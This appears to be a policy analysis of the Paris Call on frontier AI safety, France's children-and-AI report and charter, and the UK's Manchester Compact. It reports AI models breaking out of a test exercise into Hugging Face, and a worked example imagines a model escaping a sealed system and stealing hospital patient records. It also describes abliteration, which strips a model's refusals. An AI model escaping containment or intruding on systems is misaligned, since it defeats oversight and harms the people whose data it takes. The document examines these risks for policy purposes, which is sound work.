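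The shutdown promise is better because it covers models that have not been released. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July during an exercise, and a mechanism that only worked on released products would not have stopped them. But developers promise only to have the mechanism, not to use it in any particular situation. They also could not use it on an open-weight model that someone else has already downloaded.

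Developers acknowledge the related problem that people can remove a model's safeguards. Their example is abliteration, which alters a model's internal workings so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They say it is important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight models for research, innovation and safety, but they don't say how. Several signatories, including Mistral AI and Hugging Face, publish or host open models and might not have signed anything stricter.

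The rest of the section for developers covers the companies' internal practices. The developers recognise the importance of continuous risk management, real-time monitoring for new abilities, rigorous internal red teams and reporting lines that protect their own researchers. These measures are sensible, but the developers do not promise to adopt them.

### Warnings

The last commitment is to information sharing, reporting and early warning. The signatories call rapid alert systems essential for stopping one failure from causing others and want to build on existing arrangements, such as those for cybersecurity.

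The wording on incidents is softer. The participants "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones, whether among companies, among governments, or between the two. They also see value in exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. Bengio had asked the Security Council for a common system of this kind in September, and the Paris Call agrees that it would be useful.

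The signatories went further than they had to by saying they want to share "precursor signals" of serious harm, which would include near misses, as well as incidents. Governments also make a firm promise to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, through which employees and others with reasonable grounds could raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation.

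### A worked example

Suppose a California developer that has signed the Paris Call is testing a new model in a sealed computer system. On Monday the model gets out, breaks into a Lyon hospital's network and copies patient records. The developer's engineers notice on Tuesday and shut the model down. Who has to tell whom, and by when?

The signatories clearly had this sort of case in mind, because they mention "serious cyber and AI control incidents". But they have not yet agreed how to classify incidents, so the developer would have to decide for itself whether this one was serious.

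If it decides to tell a government, it has to choose which one. The developer is in the United States, which did not sign the Paris Call, and the victim is in France, which did. The Paris Call does not specify which government should be told first, or whether both should be told.

If the developer calls the French government, French officials might want to warn their partners, since the same model could be attacking hospitals elsewhere. Some partners have ways to pass on the news. The UK and Canada, for example, could use the partnership that the Cabinet Office announced in October. But the Paris Call would not require France to tell anyone, nor would it require the developer to warn its competitors, even if their models could escape in the same way.

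The participants set no deadline for sharing the information. They agreed that it should be "timely", which could mean a prompt phone call or a written report three weeks later, after legal review.

A firm deadline would have to come from other laws. Under EU data protection law, the hospital would normally have 72 hours from discovering the breach to report it to the French regulator. But the hospital might not learn that an AI model was responsible unless the developer told it, and the report could look to the regulator like any other data theft.

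If the developer kept quiet, one of its engineers could go to a government. Only the governments that signed have promised a confidential channel, so an engineer in California would have to contact a foreign one. That government could keep the engineer's name secret but could hardly stop an American company from firing them. Any compensation for the hospital would depend on existing law, because governments have only recognised that the rules on responsibility should be clearer.

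So under the Paris Call itself, nobody in this example has a definite duty to tell anyone anything by a set time. The part of the Paris Call that helped was the requirement that the developer have a way to shut the model down.

### Macron's summary

Macron posted a shorter and bolder account on X that evening. He wrote that he had obtained commitments "de tous" (from everyone) on three priorities: better independent and public evaluation of the risks of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and making model developers take responsibility. Stanciuc reproduced the post in French, and Open Magazine summarised it in English.

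Macron's wording differs most from the Paris Call on evaluation. It suggests that outsiders will test the models and that the public will see the results. The Paris Call treats these as two separate promises, both with conditions. Developers support independent testing where appropriate, and the signatories publish the non-sensitive findings of "our evaluations", which may well be those that developers and governments carry out themselves. A developer could keep both promises without the public ever reading an independent assessment of its newest model.

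Macron's account of alerts was closer to the text of the Paris Call. He wrote "mieux partager" (share better), which Open Magazine changed to "faster" sharing in its introduction. The Paris Call also refers to rapid alert systems and timely information. But Macron called this a commitment, while the signatories mostly just recognise the value of taking action in this part of the text. He also mentioned only serious incidents and left out the warning signs that come before them.

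Macron singled out developers as responsible, while the Paris Call assigns responsibility to everyone involved in AI according to their role. It also includes tasks for governments, such as clarifying the law and protecting whistleblowers. Macron did not mention those two tasks or the shutdown mechanisms, which are probably the most concrete thing the companies offered.

"From everyone" was an exaggeration as well, since the United States did not sign.

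### Who signed

The Canadian government published a list of signatories on 9 November, noting that it was being updated. The Dutch list from the next morning is different.

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | the same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Domyn, Sakana AI | the same, without Sakana AI |
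| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | none listed |

The UK probably signed, because it is on the Dutch list, which is the later of the two and comes from a signatory. The UK, Japan and Sierra Leone were missing from the first list, most likely because their approval arrived too late. Not all press reports reflected the later list, and on the evening of 10 November Stanciuc still counted six countries and ten companies.

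The first list suggested that three of the governments at Macron's meeting had not signed, including the one that had refused to sign in Paris in 2025. On the second list, all nine heads of state or government who took part had signed, and the United States was the only government at the meeting that had not.

The reason for Sakana AI's absence is less clear. The company may have withdrawn, or someone may have dropped its name by mistake while editing the list. The civil society groups are missing too, but the Dutch list has no heading for them, so their absence is weak evidence that they had stopped supporting the text.

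Google, Meta and China did not sign, as Stanciuc pointed out, so the agreement does not cover two of the largest American developers or any of the Chinese industry. OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, and a promise about incidents would have been worth very little without them, because their models had caused the summer's accidents.

### Legal force

The Élysée published the Paris Call as a press release, and the Dutch government published it as a "diplomatic statement". It is not a treaty, and it has no ratification procedure and no penalties for a government or company that ignores it.

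It also sets no deadlines for the common framework, the repository or the whistleblower channels, although the signatories want "tangible and immediate results". They did not plan a follow-up meeting or ask anyone to report on progress.

The agreement does not make any organisation responsible for carrying it out. The closest it comes is a reference to national authorities, which can use the powers their own laws already give them. It gives the international network of testers a "role" and describes any new mechanism as something to explore.

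The Call for Control, which political leaders signed in September, had asked for more, including mandatory testing before release and agreed capability thresholds, neither of which is in the Paris Call. But it was a list of requests, and no company had agreed to any of them. Macron got companies to sign the Paris Call, and seems to have accepted softer wording in return. By the end of November, Burnham was trying another approach, asking nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

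### The Seoul commitments

Companies had made similar promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where leaders obtained voluntary safety commitments from OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers, including some in China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to TVC News. The Paris Call cites these Frontier AI Safety Commitments as part of its groundwork.

The Seoul commitments were stricter in two ways. First, they set a deadline, with each company promising to publish a safety framework by the next summit. Second, each company had to explain in its framework at what point a model's risks would become intolerable, and it promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Developers make no such promise in the Paris Call and undertake only to be able to shut a model down.

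The Seoul commitments had some effect. Several large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, had published frameworks by the next summit. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody had the power to object if those thresholds were too lenient.

Governments and companies had agreed that the 2025 summit in Paris would deal with this by defining red lines, or levels of risk that would require international action. According to TVC News, the summit "went the other way", and Anthropic called it a "missed opportunity". CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* attributed the change of direction largely to the hosts. Macron wanted to convey optimism about AI, and the summit moved from safety towards getting people to use the technology. In November 2026 he was returning to a subject that his own summit had pushed aside, and the red lines had still not been defined.

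The Paris Call adds some things that would be useful if carried out. Governments signed it alongside the companies, which gives them responsibilities of their own. Publishing results in a common format could also make it easier for outsiders to notice when a company's safety framework is too lenient. But fewer of the big developers took part than in Seoul, and none of the Chinese ones returned.

### The White House accord

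American companies had also made separate voluntary promises to their own government. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Like the Paris Call, the accord is not a law, but dates were later set for its promises.

On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to a Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were to follow by 31 January 2027.

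With these dates, anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor, while it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to support independent evaluation "as appropriate". The accord also covers Google and Meta, which did not join the Paris Call. Its weakness is that one government negotiated it with its own companies, and other countries have no part in it. An accident at an American company could easily harm those countries, as it did the hospital in the example. OpenAI and Anthropic have made both sets of promises, so the American audits may be the first real test of their Paris promises.

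### Criticism

Stanciuc reported that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), an independent non-profit in Paris, had complained that the Paris Call lacked enforcement power. She noted that companies had promised shutdown switches and outside testing, but there were no shared limits on risk.

The criticism fits what the group had been arguing for more than a year. The journalist Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. In a press release for that call, CeSIA (2025) argued that only an international agreement, not fragmented national efforts, could manage a technology without borders. The Paris Call is international, but its strictest promise depends on national standards, so CeSIA's objection applies to it fairly directly.

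In *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"), published before the Paris Call, CeSIA supported an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that sets nuclear safety standards and sends out inspectors. Such an agency could set common red lines and check that countries and companies respected them. CeSIA accepted that a data centre is very different from a nuclear plant but thought some inspection methods would carry over. It expected voluntary principles to end up neglected, circumvented or ignored.

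Other safety groups signed, including SaferAI, Bengio's LawZero and AI Safety Connect. AI Safety Connect, which is on the Canadian list, had hosted a presentation of the red lines campaign in New York in 2025. These groups may want much the same things as CeSIA and see the Paris Call as a step towards them.

Neither the Élysée nor the companies are known to have answered CeSIA. The closest thing to a reply is the end of Macron's post, written before the criticism appeared, where he promised safety "garantie par l'engagement de chacun" (guaranteed by everyone's commitment). A defender of the Paris Call could argue that companies would probably not have signed a text with binding limits, and that governments need their cooperation to learn about incidents. This is reasonable, but would be more convincing if voluntary promises had worked better so far. As Barrot had noted, the July accidents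 came after promises of better security.

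## Did the call prepare Macron's announcements of the next day?

The call probably did not prepare the next day's announcements. Macron planned both days, and much of the work behind the announcements was already months old when the leaders met. But he described the call and the announcements as parts of one policy, and OpenAI took part in both.

At 07:00 on Tuesday 10 November, the Élysée issued a press release about a report on generative AI. That morning, news outlets reported that Macron wanted to ban AI wherever it threatened children, which he had already told a newspaper by the previous evening. During the day, he attended a summit on childhood at the Paris Peace Forum and a working meeting on protecting children from digital risks. At 19:25 the Élysée published the children's charter, a set of commitments to make AI safer for children.

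### The commission's report

The report came from a commission of nine experts on "generative AI and vulnerabilities". The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique (CIANum), which exists to inform public debate on digital technology, set up the commission. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, had asked for the report on 20 February 2026, according to CIANum's *Protéger sans empêcher* ("Protecting without hindering"). Serena Villata, one of the commission's three co-chairs, said in the CNRS's *IA : tous vulnérables* that the aim was to continue a national discussion about the effect of digital technology on democracy, which Macron had opened in late 2025.

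Villata is a computer scientist who uses AI to analyse propaganda and hate speech. Her co-chairs, Amine Benyamina and Raphaël Gaillard, are professors of psychiatry, and Benyamina also specialises in addiction. The other members were the neuropsychologist Sylvie Chokron, the economist Joëlle Toledano, the law professors Juliette Sénéchal and Célia Zolynski, Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics, which investigates algorithms, and Marie Cohen-Skalli of Emmaüs Connect, which helps people who struggle to get online. The group is well suited to studying how chatbots affect their users, but not to advising on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

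The commission held 55 hearings with health professionals, researchers, companies, regulators and child protection groups. According to the Élysée's *Remise du rapport de la Commission d’experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026), France had 33 million generative AI users at the start of the year, and a quarter of French people fear its risks. The Conseil de l’IA et du numérique instead puts distrust at 25% among users and 75% among non-users. Since about half the population uses generative AI, national distrust should be closer to 50%. The Élysée may have applied the figure for users to everyone.

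Among the risks to individuals, the commission worries most about "cognitive debt", which people build up by handing their thinking, writing and decisions to a machine. Gaillard considers this the main danger because people who delegate a skill stop acquiring it. The commission cites MIT researchers who found that using chatbots for writing tasks reduced "cognitive amplitude" by 55%. That figure comes from one kind of task, and someone whose brain does less work while a chatbot helps with an essay has not necessarily lost the ability to write one.

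The commission also describes emotional dependence. Many chatbots flatter their users and imitate a human personality, especially AI companions, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. The commission also finds that generative AI makes online abuse cheap and fast to produce, especially *deepfakes* (realistic fake images, video or audio), which mainly target women.

The commission considers children particularly vulnerable because their brains are still developing. It reports that 92% of teenagers say they spend more time on these tools than they would like. This figure measures regret rather than harm, but it suggests that many teenagers find the products hard to put down. CIANum's full report also has a section on toys with built-in AI, which it calls a new area of vulnerability.

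Much of the report is not about children. According to the commission, 73% of French people now use generative AI to get information, and 16% used it to help decide their vote in the latest municipal elections. The commission also warns of an "economy of cognition", in which companies make money from how people think. A social network can sell advertisers a user's attention, but a chatbot company may also know the user's worries and how they make decisions, which could be worth more. This is a forecast, since the commission accepts that business models for generative AI are still taking shape.

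The commission made 18 recommendations. Xinhua's *French experts recommend tighter regulation of generative AI* (2026) and Le Fil IA's *Pour rester en France, ChatGPT et Gemini pourraient devoir passer un examen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French press article, describe the main ones:

- Companies should have to pass an assessment by experts from several disciplines before they can put a consumer generative AI system on the market, and to keep it there. Professional tools would be exempt.
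- Regulators should strictly limit excessive flattery and imitation of humans, starting at the design stage.
- Authorities and approved researchers should get access to data on how companies train their models, how people use them and how they make money.
- The government should have a protocol for detecting and responding quickly to AI-driven disinformation.
- Schools and others should teach people about AI on a large scale, from an early age.
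- Minors should have dedicated protections, and the authorities should crack down harder on AI-generated child abuse material and sexual images made without consent.

The assessment is the most burdensome of these. Le Fil IA compares it to the approval of medicines, where the manufacturer has to show that a product is safe enough before selling it. The comparison is helpful, but companies change their chatbots much more often than a pill's formula changes, so a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new assessment. Assessing every update would often leave French users waiting for versions that people elsewhere already had, but if no updates were assessed, a company could pass with a cautious chatbot and make it more flattering a month later.

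The commission acknowledges that AI tools offer opportunities which people should take under the right conditions, and its recommendations do not amount to a ban on AI for children. It aims most of them at companies and authorities because it believes that users and their families should not carry the burden of protection.

### What Macron proposed to ban

Macron made his remarks on a ban in an interview with the business newspaper *Les Echos*, which put it online on the evening of Monday 9 November. La Télé's *Macron veut interdire l'IA aux enfants en cas de risque* (2026), a report from the Swiss news agency ATS, quotes him as saying that if "certains usages de l'IA" (certain uses of AI) put children at risk, "il faut l'interdire" (it must be banned). He mentioned their mental health and brains. He also said that AI should not be the Wild West, and that the present system had to change,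 up to and including a ban if it was bad.

Macron's statement was narrower than most of the headlines. He spoke of going as far as a ban, but only on certain uses and only if they are risky. He does not seem to have listed the uses. Loupia (2026), in *Chatbots, jouets connectés*, put chatbots and connected toys in her headline, but those are products, and a child can use the same chatbot to revise for a geography test or to talk about self-harm.

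Macron can't ban anything by himself. He would need a law, probably a European one. The EU's AI Act generally stops member states from adding their own restrictions on the marketing of AI systems unless the Act allows it. The Act already prohibits systems that exploit people's age to distort their behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. But it would be hard to use that prohibition against a chatbot that makes a teenager slightly lonelier or worse at writing. The commission found that current law only partially covers the vulnerabilities created by generative AI and is not well suited to them.

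Macron seems to accept this, since he told *Les Echos* that France would back European regulation and push the Americans, the Canadians and others to follow. The EU's two obvious opportunities are the Kids Act, a law on protecting young people that is still in development, and the revision of the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, due in 2027. France has more freedom in areas it controls itself, such as what schools let pupils use. Macron was still fighting in November for a similar restriction on social networks for under-15s, so a ban on risky uses of AI could also take a while.

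### Arguments about a ban

The most common objection is that children would lose something useful. OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) argues that AI can help students understand difficult concepts, practise a language and prepare for job interviews, and that it could help those with the fewest other resources most. OpenAI has a commercial interest in young users, but the commission, which has none, also found that AI can help children learn if the tools are well designed and used in the right setting.

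A supporter of Macron's proposal could reply that it still allows the geography revision and removes only the dangerous uses. This argument works well for a companion app that only simulates a relationship, but less well for a general chatbot, because the same model handles both the revision and the late-night conversation. In practice, the law would have to specify how the company's chatbot should behave with a child, which is closer to the commission's recommendation on flattery and imitation of humans than to a ban.

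Enforcement is harder, because a company can only treat children differently if it knows which users are children. It would have to check everyone's age or guess it from how they write. Age checks mean collecting more personal data, and the commission is already worried about how much chatbots collect. Another company could reduce this problem by confirming that a user is over a certain age without passing on their name. But teenagers can borrow a parent's account, and some will be able to run an open-weight model at home, where no company can check their age. A ban can still be worthwhile without stopping every teenager, because most children use whatever is popular and easy to find.

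Then there is the question of how much evidence a ban should need. "Risk" could mean a proven harm or a plausible worry, and research on children and chatbots is still young. Macron's supporters can point out that children grow up faster than researchers can complete long-term studies, and that by the time anyone is certain, it will be too late for the first group. I.e. someone has to bear the cost of not knowing, and they would rather it was the companies. This seems to me-

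 a stronger argument for testing new products before release than for banning uses that are already widespread.

A ban for children would also miss part of the problem. Gaillard thinks cognitive weakening affects adults as well as the young. It is reasonable to treat adults differently because they can decide for themselves what to risk, but exempting them would not address the information and election problems that take up much of the commission's report.

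### The children's charter

The Élysée's *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026) appeared under the name of a "Coalition for children's rights and protection in the age of AI". After a preamble and some common principles, most of its headings concern research. They include a joint commitment to independent research and two annexes, one on organising the research programme and one on evaluating AI systems and communicating the results.

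OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, published two days later, confirms that the company had signed and describes the safeguards for researchers. The researchers keep control of their conclusions and will publish their findings even when the results are negative or inconclusive. Without these safeguards, a company that pays for research might be tempted to withhold findings it dislikes.

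OpenAI also promised $2 million for the coalition's research network to develop tools for measuring the risks and benefits of AI for children. The money is useful, but it is less than the UK's AI Security Institute spends in two weeks.

Macron told *Les Echos* that companies would accept the principle of a "pre-audit" and "pre-certification", with a study of each model before it reached children. After the forum, the Élysée wrote of concrete commitments to ensure that AI tools "destinés aux enfants" (intended for children) are tested and evaluated first. OpenAI's statement is weaker, mentioning neither certification nor a promise to hold back a product until someone has tested it.

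Two phrases leave companies a lot of discretion. A company could accept a principle without submitting a model to an examiner, and it is unclear who the examiner would be. Many children also use general chatbots, which a company could say are not "intended for children". The commission's proposal avoids this gap because it covers all consumer systems.

The three measures would apply differently to a talking teddy bear that a toy company builds on a large developer's model. Under the commission's proposal, the bear would probably need an assessment before it went on sale. Under the charter, the developer may have promised to support testing, but the toy company has promised nothing unless it signed too. Under Macron's ban, the authorities could withdraw the bear from sale, but only once a law existed and somebody had shown that the bear was risky.

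The Élysée had announced beforehand that Anthropic would join OpenAI in signing the charter. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates was among dozens of countries that signed a declaration at the forum. This may be the charter, but it could also be a companion text for governments, since the ATS report describes the charter as a commitment by AI laboratories. Dozens of countries would be a much larger group than the nine governments that signed the Paris Call.

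EconoTimes' *Macron Urges Bans on AI Uses That Put Children at Risk* (2026) describes the charter's commitments as voluntary and the coalition as separate from the expert commission. So even the events of 10 November had more than one origin. The Élysée hoped, however, that the charter would inform debates on new laws in France and the EU.

### The case for a link

The best evidence for a link is Macron's description of his policy. In the *Les Echos* interview he said he wanted a framework that took account of dangers to children, democratic security and national security. He also said "we" were creating the beginnings of regulation for frontier AI. The commission dealt with the first two dangers and the leaders' meeting with the third, so he clearly saw the two initiatives as related.

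The Élysée also connected the two days, covering both on its Peace Forum page under a theme that included children and AI. The ATS report does the same and confirms that Carney, Støre and Stubb were on Monday's video call. But neither claimed that the first day prepared the second.

OpenAI signed both the Paris Call and the charter, and Anthropic signed the Paris Call and was due to sign the charter. The two texts also share the idea that outsiders should evaluate AI systems. Executives may have discussed the charter with Macron on Monday, or agreeing to one text may have made it easier to agree to the other. But both companies had been talking to governments about safety for months, and independent evaluation was a common request well before November.

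### The case against

The dates are the main evidence that the call did not prepare the announcements. Le Hénanff commissioned the report almost nine months before the call, and four months before Macron took AI executives to the G7 summit at Evian. CIANum originally planned to submit it in September. It may have been late, or the Élysée may have held it back for the Peace Forum. Holding it back would mean that Tuesday's announcements were carefully planned, but not that they resulted from Monday's call.

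Work on children and AI had also been going on elsewhere. On 2 June OpenAI called for global standards on youth safety and a dedicated institute, and presented this as part of its plans for the G7 summit. The charter has a research programme and an annex on methods, which take more than a night to draft. By Monday evening the Élysée could already say what the charter would contain and name two of the companies.

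The subjects were different too. The Paris Call is about frontier models and warns of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The commission and the charter deal with products that ordinary people use, many of which do not need a frontier model. For example, a toy can flatter a six-year-old using a cheap, old model. Downing Street's readout of the call does not mention children either, though that is weak evidence that the leaders did not discuss them.

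### When Macron spoke about a ban

Some of the confusion comes from news coverage. Euronews' *Macron wants AI banned wherever it threatens children* (2026) came out on Tuesday morning, so readers could easily mistake the remarks for a new announcement made after the call. Hürriyet Daily News' *Macron wants AI ban wherever it threatens children* also appeared on Tuesday but correctly dated the remarks to 9 November.

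| Paris time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 November, 18:18 | Downing Street publishes its readout of the call |
| 19:40 | The Prime Minister of Canada publishes the Paris Call, assuming the website shows Ottawa time |
| 20:35 | The Élysée publishes the Paris Call |
| Evening, by 22:00 | *Les Echos* puts the interview online |
| 10 November, 07:00 | The Élysée announces the commission's report |
| 10:56 | Euronews reports the remarks on a ban |
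| 19:25 | The Élysée publishes the children's charter |

The whole meeting had probably finished by 19:40, when Canada released the text. The interview went online that evening, and the newspaper needed time to edit it first, so Macron probably spoke about a ban before the call ended, and perhaps before it began. The exact time of the interview is unknown. He could have given it straight after the meeting, but the schedule would have been tight.

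The evidence suggests that the call and the announcements were two planned events in the same week. Macron used both to promote the same broad policy, and the Peace Forum was a good occasion for them. An agenda or a participant's account showing that the leaders discussed children on Monday would strengthen the case for a link, but even then, the commission would have finished its report before they met.

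## What has the UK done with its plan to put AI first at the G20?

On 9 November Burnham told the other leaders that AI would be at the top of the G20's agenda, repeating a promise he had made in New York seven weeks earlier. At the end of November he named the plan the Manchester Compact and gave it four principles, each about a sentence long. The harder work of getting the United States and China to agree to the same text had barely begun.

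### September in New York

Burnham first made the offer to reporters on the eve of the UN General Assembly. He said Britain was "uniquely positioned to play a leadership role on AI" because of its relationships with the EU, the US and China, and that AISI's expertise could help it act as an "honest broker". *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) took this from Politico, which considered it Burnham's most significant statement on AI risk so far. Burnham added that he had thought again after warnings from people who knew the technology, though he didn't want to become a "doom-monger".

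Burnham's view of AI had changed quickly. Shortly before he took office in July, Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question* found that he and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself.

On the same trip, Burnham said it was possible to be "clear-eyed" about both the benefits and the risks, according to ABC News' *Andy Burnham seeks common ground with Trump at the UN* (2026). The same phrase appears in the readout of the November call, so it was probably his own rather than an official's.

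Burnham gave the speech on the evening of 22 September. He told the General Assembly that "fundamental decisions on this technology are too important to be left to chance" and that elected governments should take them. Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, took this to mean governments and not tech companies. Burnham promised to put AI at the heart of the UK's presidency and to work towards a single set of global principles and standards. The Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) quotes him as saying that these should secure the transparency and access that governments need to prepare.

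"Access" was in dispute that month. Koopman reported that Anthropic had just declined to let AISI test its latest model before release. MPs had also summoned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to a hearing on whether such testing should be compulsory.

Burnham also argued that Britain should be the broker. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, a Norwegian report on the speech, lists his reasons: Britain is America's closest ally, has deep ties with the EU, cooperates with China, India and Brazil, and has seats at the UN Security Council, in the Commonwealth and in a Pacific trade pact. Few countries could match these advantages. But a broker is supposed to be neutral, and on the same day Burnham announced a partnership with the US on military AI. *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes the partnership as a way to deter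 "our adversaries", and Chinese officials may well have wondered whether that included China.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham set out the compact before the Liaison Committee on 30 November, and the Prime Minister's Office published the four principles the same day. In brief:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
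- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

He went a little further in front of the MPs, saying the independent experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript Byrne published. That would be a big change from the present system, in which AISI tests what a company chooses to give it. An expert inside a lab could see a problem during training, months before there is a product to test.

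The letter from AISI's directors directly prompted the announcement. They told Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. They also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and have not been reliably proven to work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham was especially concerned about *recursive self-improvement*, where AI builds better AI with little or no human involvement.

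The principles are general enough that almost any government could support them. The disagreements will start with the details. AISI is to publish some of these as proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. "Report incidents quickly", for instance, like the Paris Call, leaves open questions such as who receives the report and by when. Burnham left these matters unsettled on 30 November, when he called the principles the start of a conversation and said the UK had no "monopoly on the wisdom".

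The UK takes over the G20 presidency at the Miami summit. According to *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (Cabinet Office, 2026), it will host its own summit on 27 and 28 November 2027 in Manchester, where Burnham used to be mayor.

### What the government announced at home

The week before the hearing, a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were continuing. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he ordered an urgent investigation into the cause, an expert-led review of the lessons for the rest of government, and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences.

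The main legislation is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and those that broke the rules would face larger fines.

The bill does not yet cover government services like the DWP. The government said it would table an amendment that commits it only to reviewing whether the rules should apply to them. A National Cyber Action Plan was due on 9 December. Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

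These measures protect possible targets of attack but put few new duties on the companies that build frontier models, except perhaps as owners of data centres. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants an international agreement on regulating those companies before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home.

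There are reasonable arguments for that order. A British law could put companies off releasing models in the UK, and it would do little about a model developed in California or Hangzhou. But while Britain waits, AISI has no legal right to test anything, and Britain would be asking other countries to accept standards it has not yet made its own companies follow. A short law giving AISI access to models would probably not get in the way of a G20 agreement, and would give British negotiators an example to point to.

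### How the compact compares with the Paris Call

The UK had joined the Paris Call three weeks earlier, judging by the Dutch government's list of signatories. The two sets of promises should therefore be compatible, and they mostly are.

| Subject | Manchester Compact | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | People can tell when AI goes wrong and step in | Developers can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use |
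| Openness | Developers tell governments and the public about the risks | Developers disclose abilities, shortcomings and known risks; signatories publish non-sensitive findings |
| Incidents | Developers report them quickly | Signatories "recognize the value" of agreed categories and timely sharing |
| Independent checks | Experts can check how developers manage risks | Developers support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
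| Benefits and misuse | AI serves science and medicine and stays out of bad hands | Signatories want "safe adoption" and the benefits of open-weight models |

The compact's treatment of human control is broader than the Paris Call's but less useful. Engineers can build the shutdown mechanism in the Paris Call and inspectors can check that it works, whereas the compact's goal that "AI does what we want" is an unsolved research problem. The compact does include noticing that something has gone wrong, which has to happen before anyone decides to shut a system down.

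The two are close on openness, although the Paris signatories also plan a standard format and a shared repository for their results.

The compact is firmer on incidents, though neither text sets a deadline for reporting them. The UK could borrow one from its own bill, which would give a hospital or a water company 24 hours to report a serious attack. It would be odd to hold the company whose model carried out the attack to a weaker requirement.

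The compact could make the most difference to independent checks. Under the Paris Call, a company can keep its existing arrangements and still refuse to show AISI a model before release, as Anthropic did in September. It would be harder for a company to do that while claiming that independent experts can check its work. Burnham's version has no conditions so far, but it is much shorter, and lawyers tend to add conditions when they write the full text.

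The main conflict is over open-weight models. Burnham told the MPs that developers should focus on how to concentrate models "in the hands of good actors". That is impossible with a model that anyone can download, and the Paris signatories wanted to preserve the benefits of such models. If the UK means what Burnham said, it will have to argue with France as well as China, whose companies make many of the best open models.

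Several measures in the Paris Call, including protection for whistleblowers and clearer laws on who is responsible for damage, have no equivalent in the four principles. AISI's standards may cover some of these measures.

No available source shows that the UK drew the compact from the Paris Call, or that France drew on British plans. The government's announcement does not mention the Paris Call. When Burnham explained to MPs where his principles came from, he named AISI, the AI companies and "conversations with other leaders". Those conversations could include the call Macron chaired, but Burnham had many others.

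The dates also suggest a common origin. Burnham asked for transparency and access in September, before the Paris Call existed, and Altman and Bengio asked the Security Council for incident reporting the next day. Byrne thought the principles echoed those of his committee, which had reported two weeks before the hearing. By November these ideas were familiar to people working on the subject, so two governments could easily have arrived at similar lists without copying.

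### How the G20 reaches agreement

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and it holds no votes. Officials negotiate a declaration line by line over the year, and leaders agree to it by consensus. The declaration is not legally binding.

The presidency chooses the themes, chairs the meetings, invites guests and usually writes the first draft, but it can't outvote a member that objects.

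If the UK's draft committed members to making AI developers report serious incidents within 24 hours, the United States might object to compelling developers, and China might object to sending reports to a foreign body. Officials could then settle on a sentence that "encourages timely reporting, in line with national circumstances", which every member could sign but which would not require any developer to change anything.

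A presidency can sometimes work around an objection, as South Africa did in November 2025 when it got a leaders' declaration adopted despite a United States boycott of its summit. An agreement on AI without the United States would be a poor result for safety, since most of the leading developers are American.

A consensus would also have to include Russia. In *PM speech at UNGA* (Burnham, 2026), Burnham asked the world to agree on AI, but he also accused Russian agencies of spreading lies in Britain and trying to interfere in its 2019 election. He may have been right to raise this, but Russian officials have little reason to help him.

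The G20's membership is quite different from the Paris Call's. Only four of the nine governments on the Dutch list (Canada, France, Japan and the UK) are G20 members in their own right. The Netherlands and Finland are represented through the EU and Sierra Leone through the African Union, while Norway and Bahrain would need an invitation. But the G20 includes both the United States and China, which is the best reason for Burnham to have chosen it.

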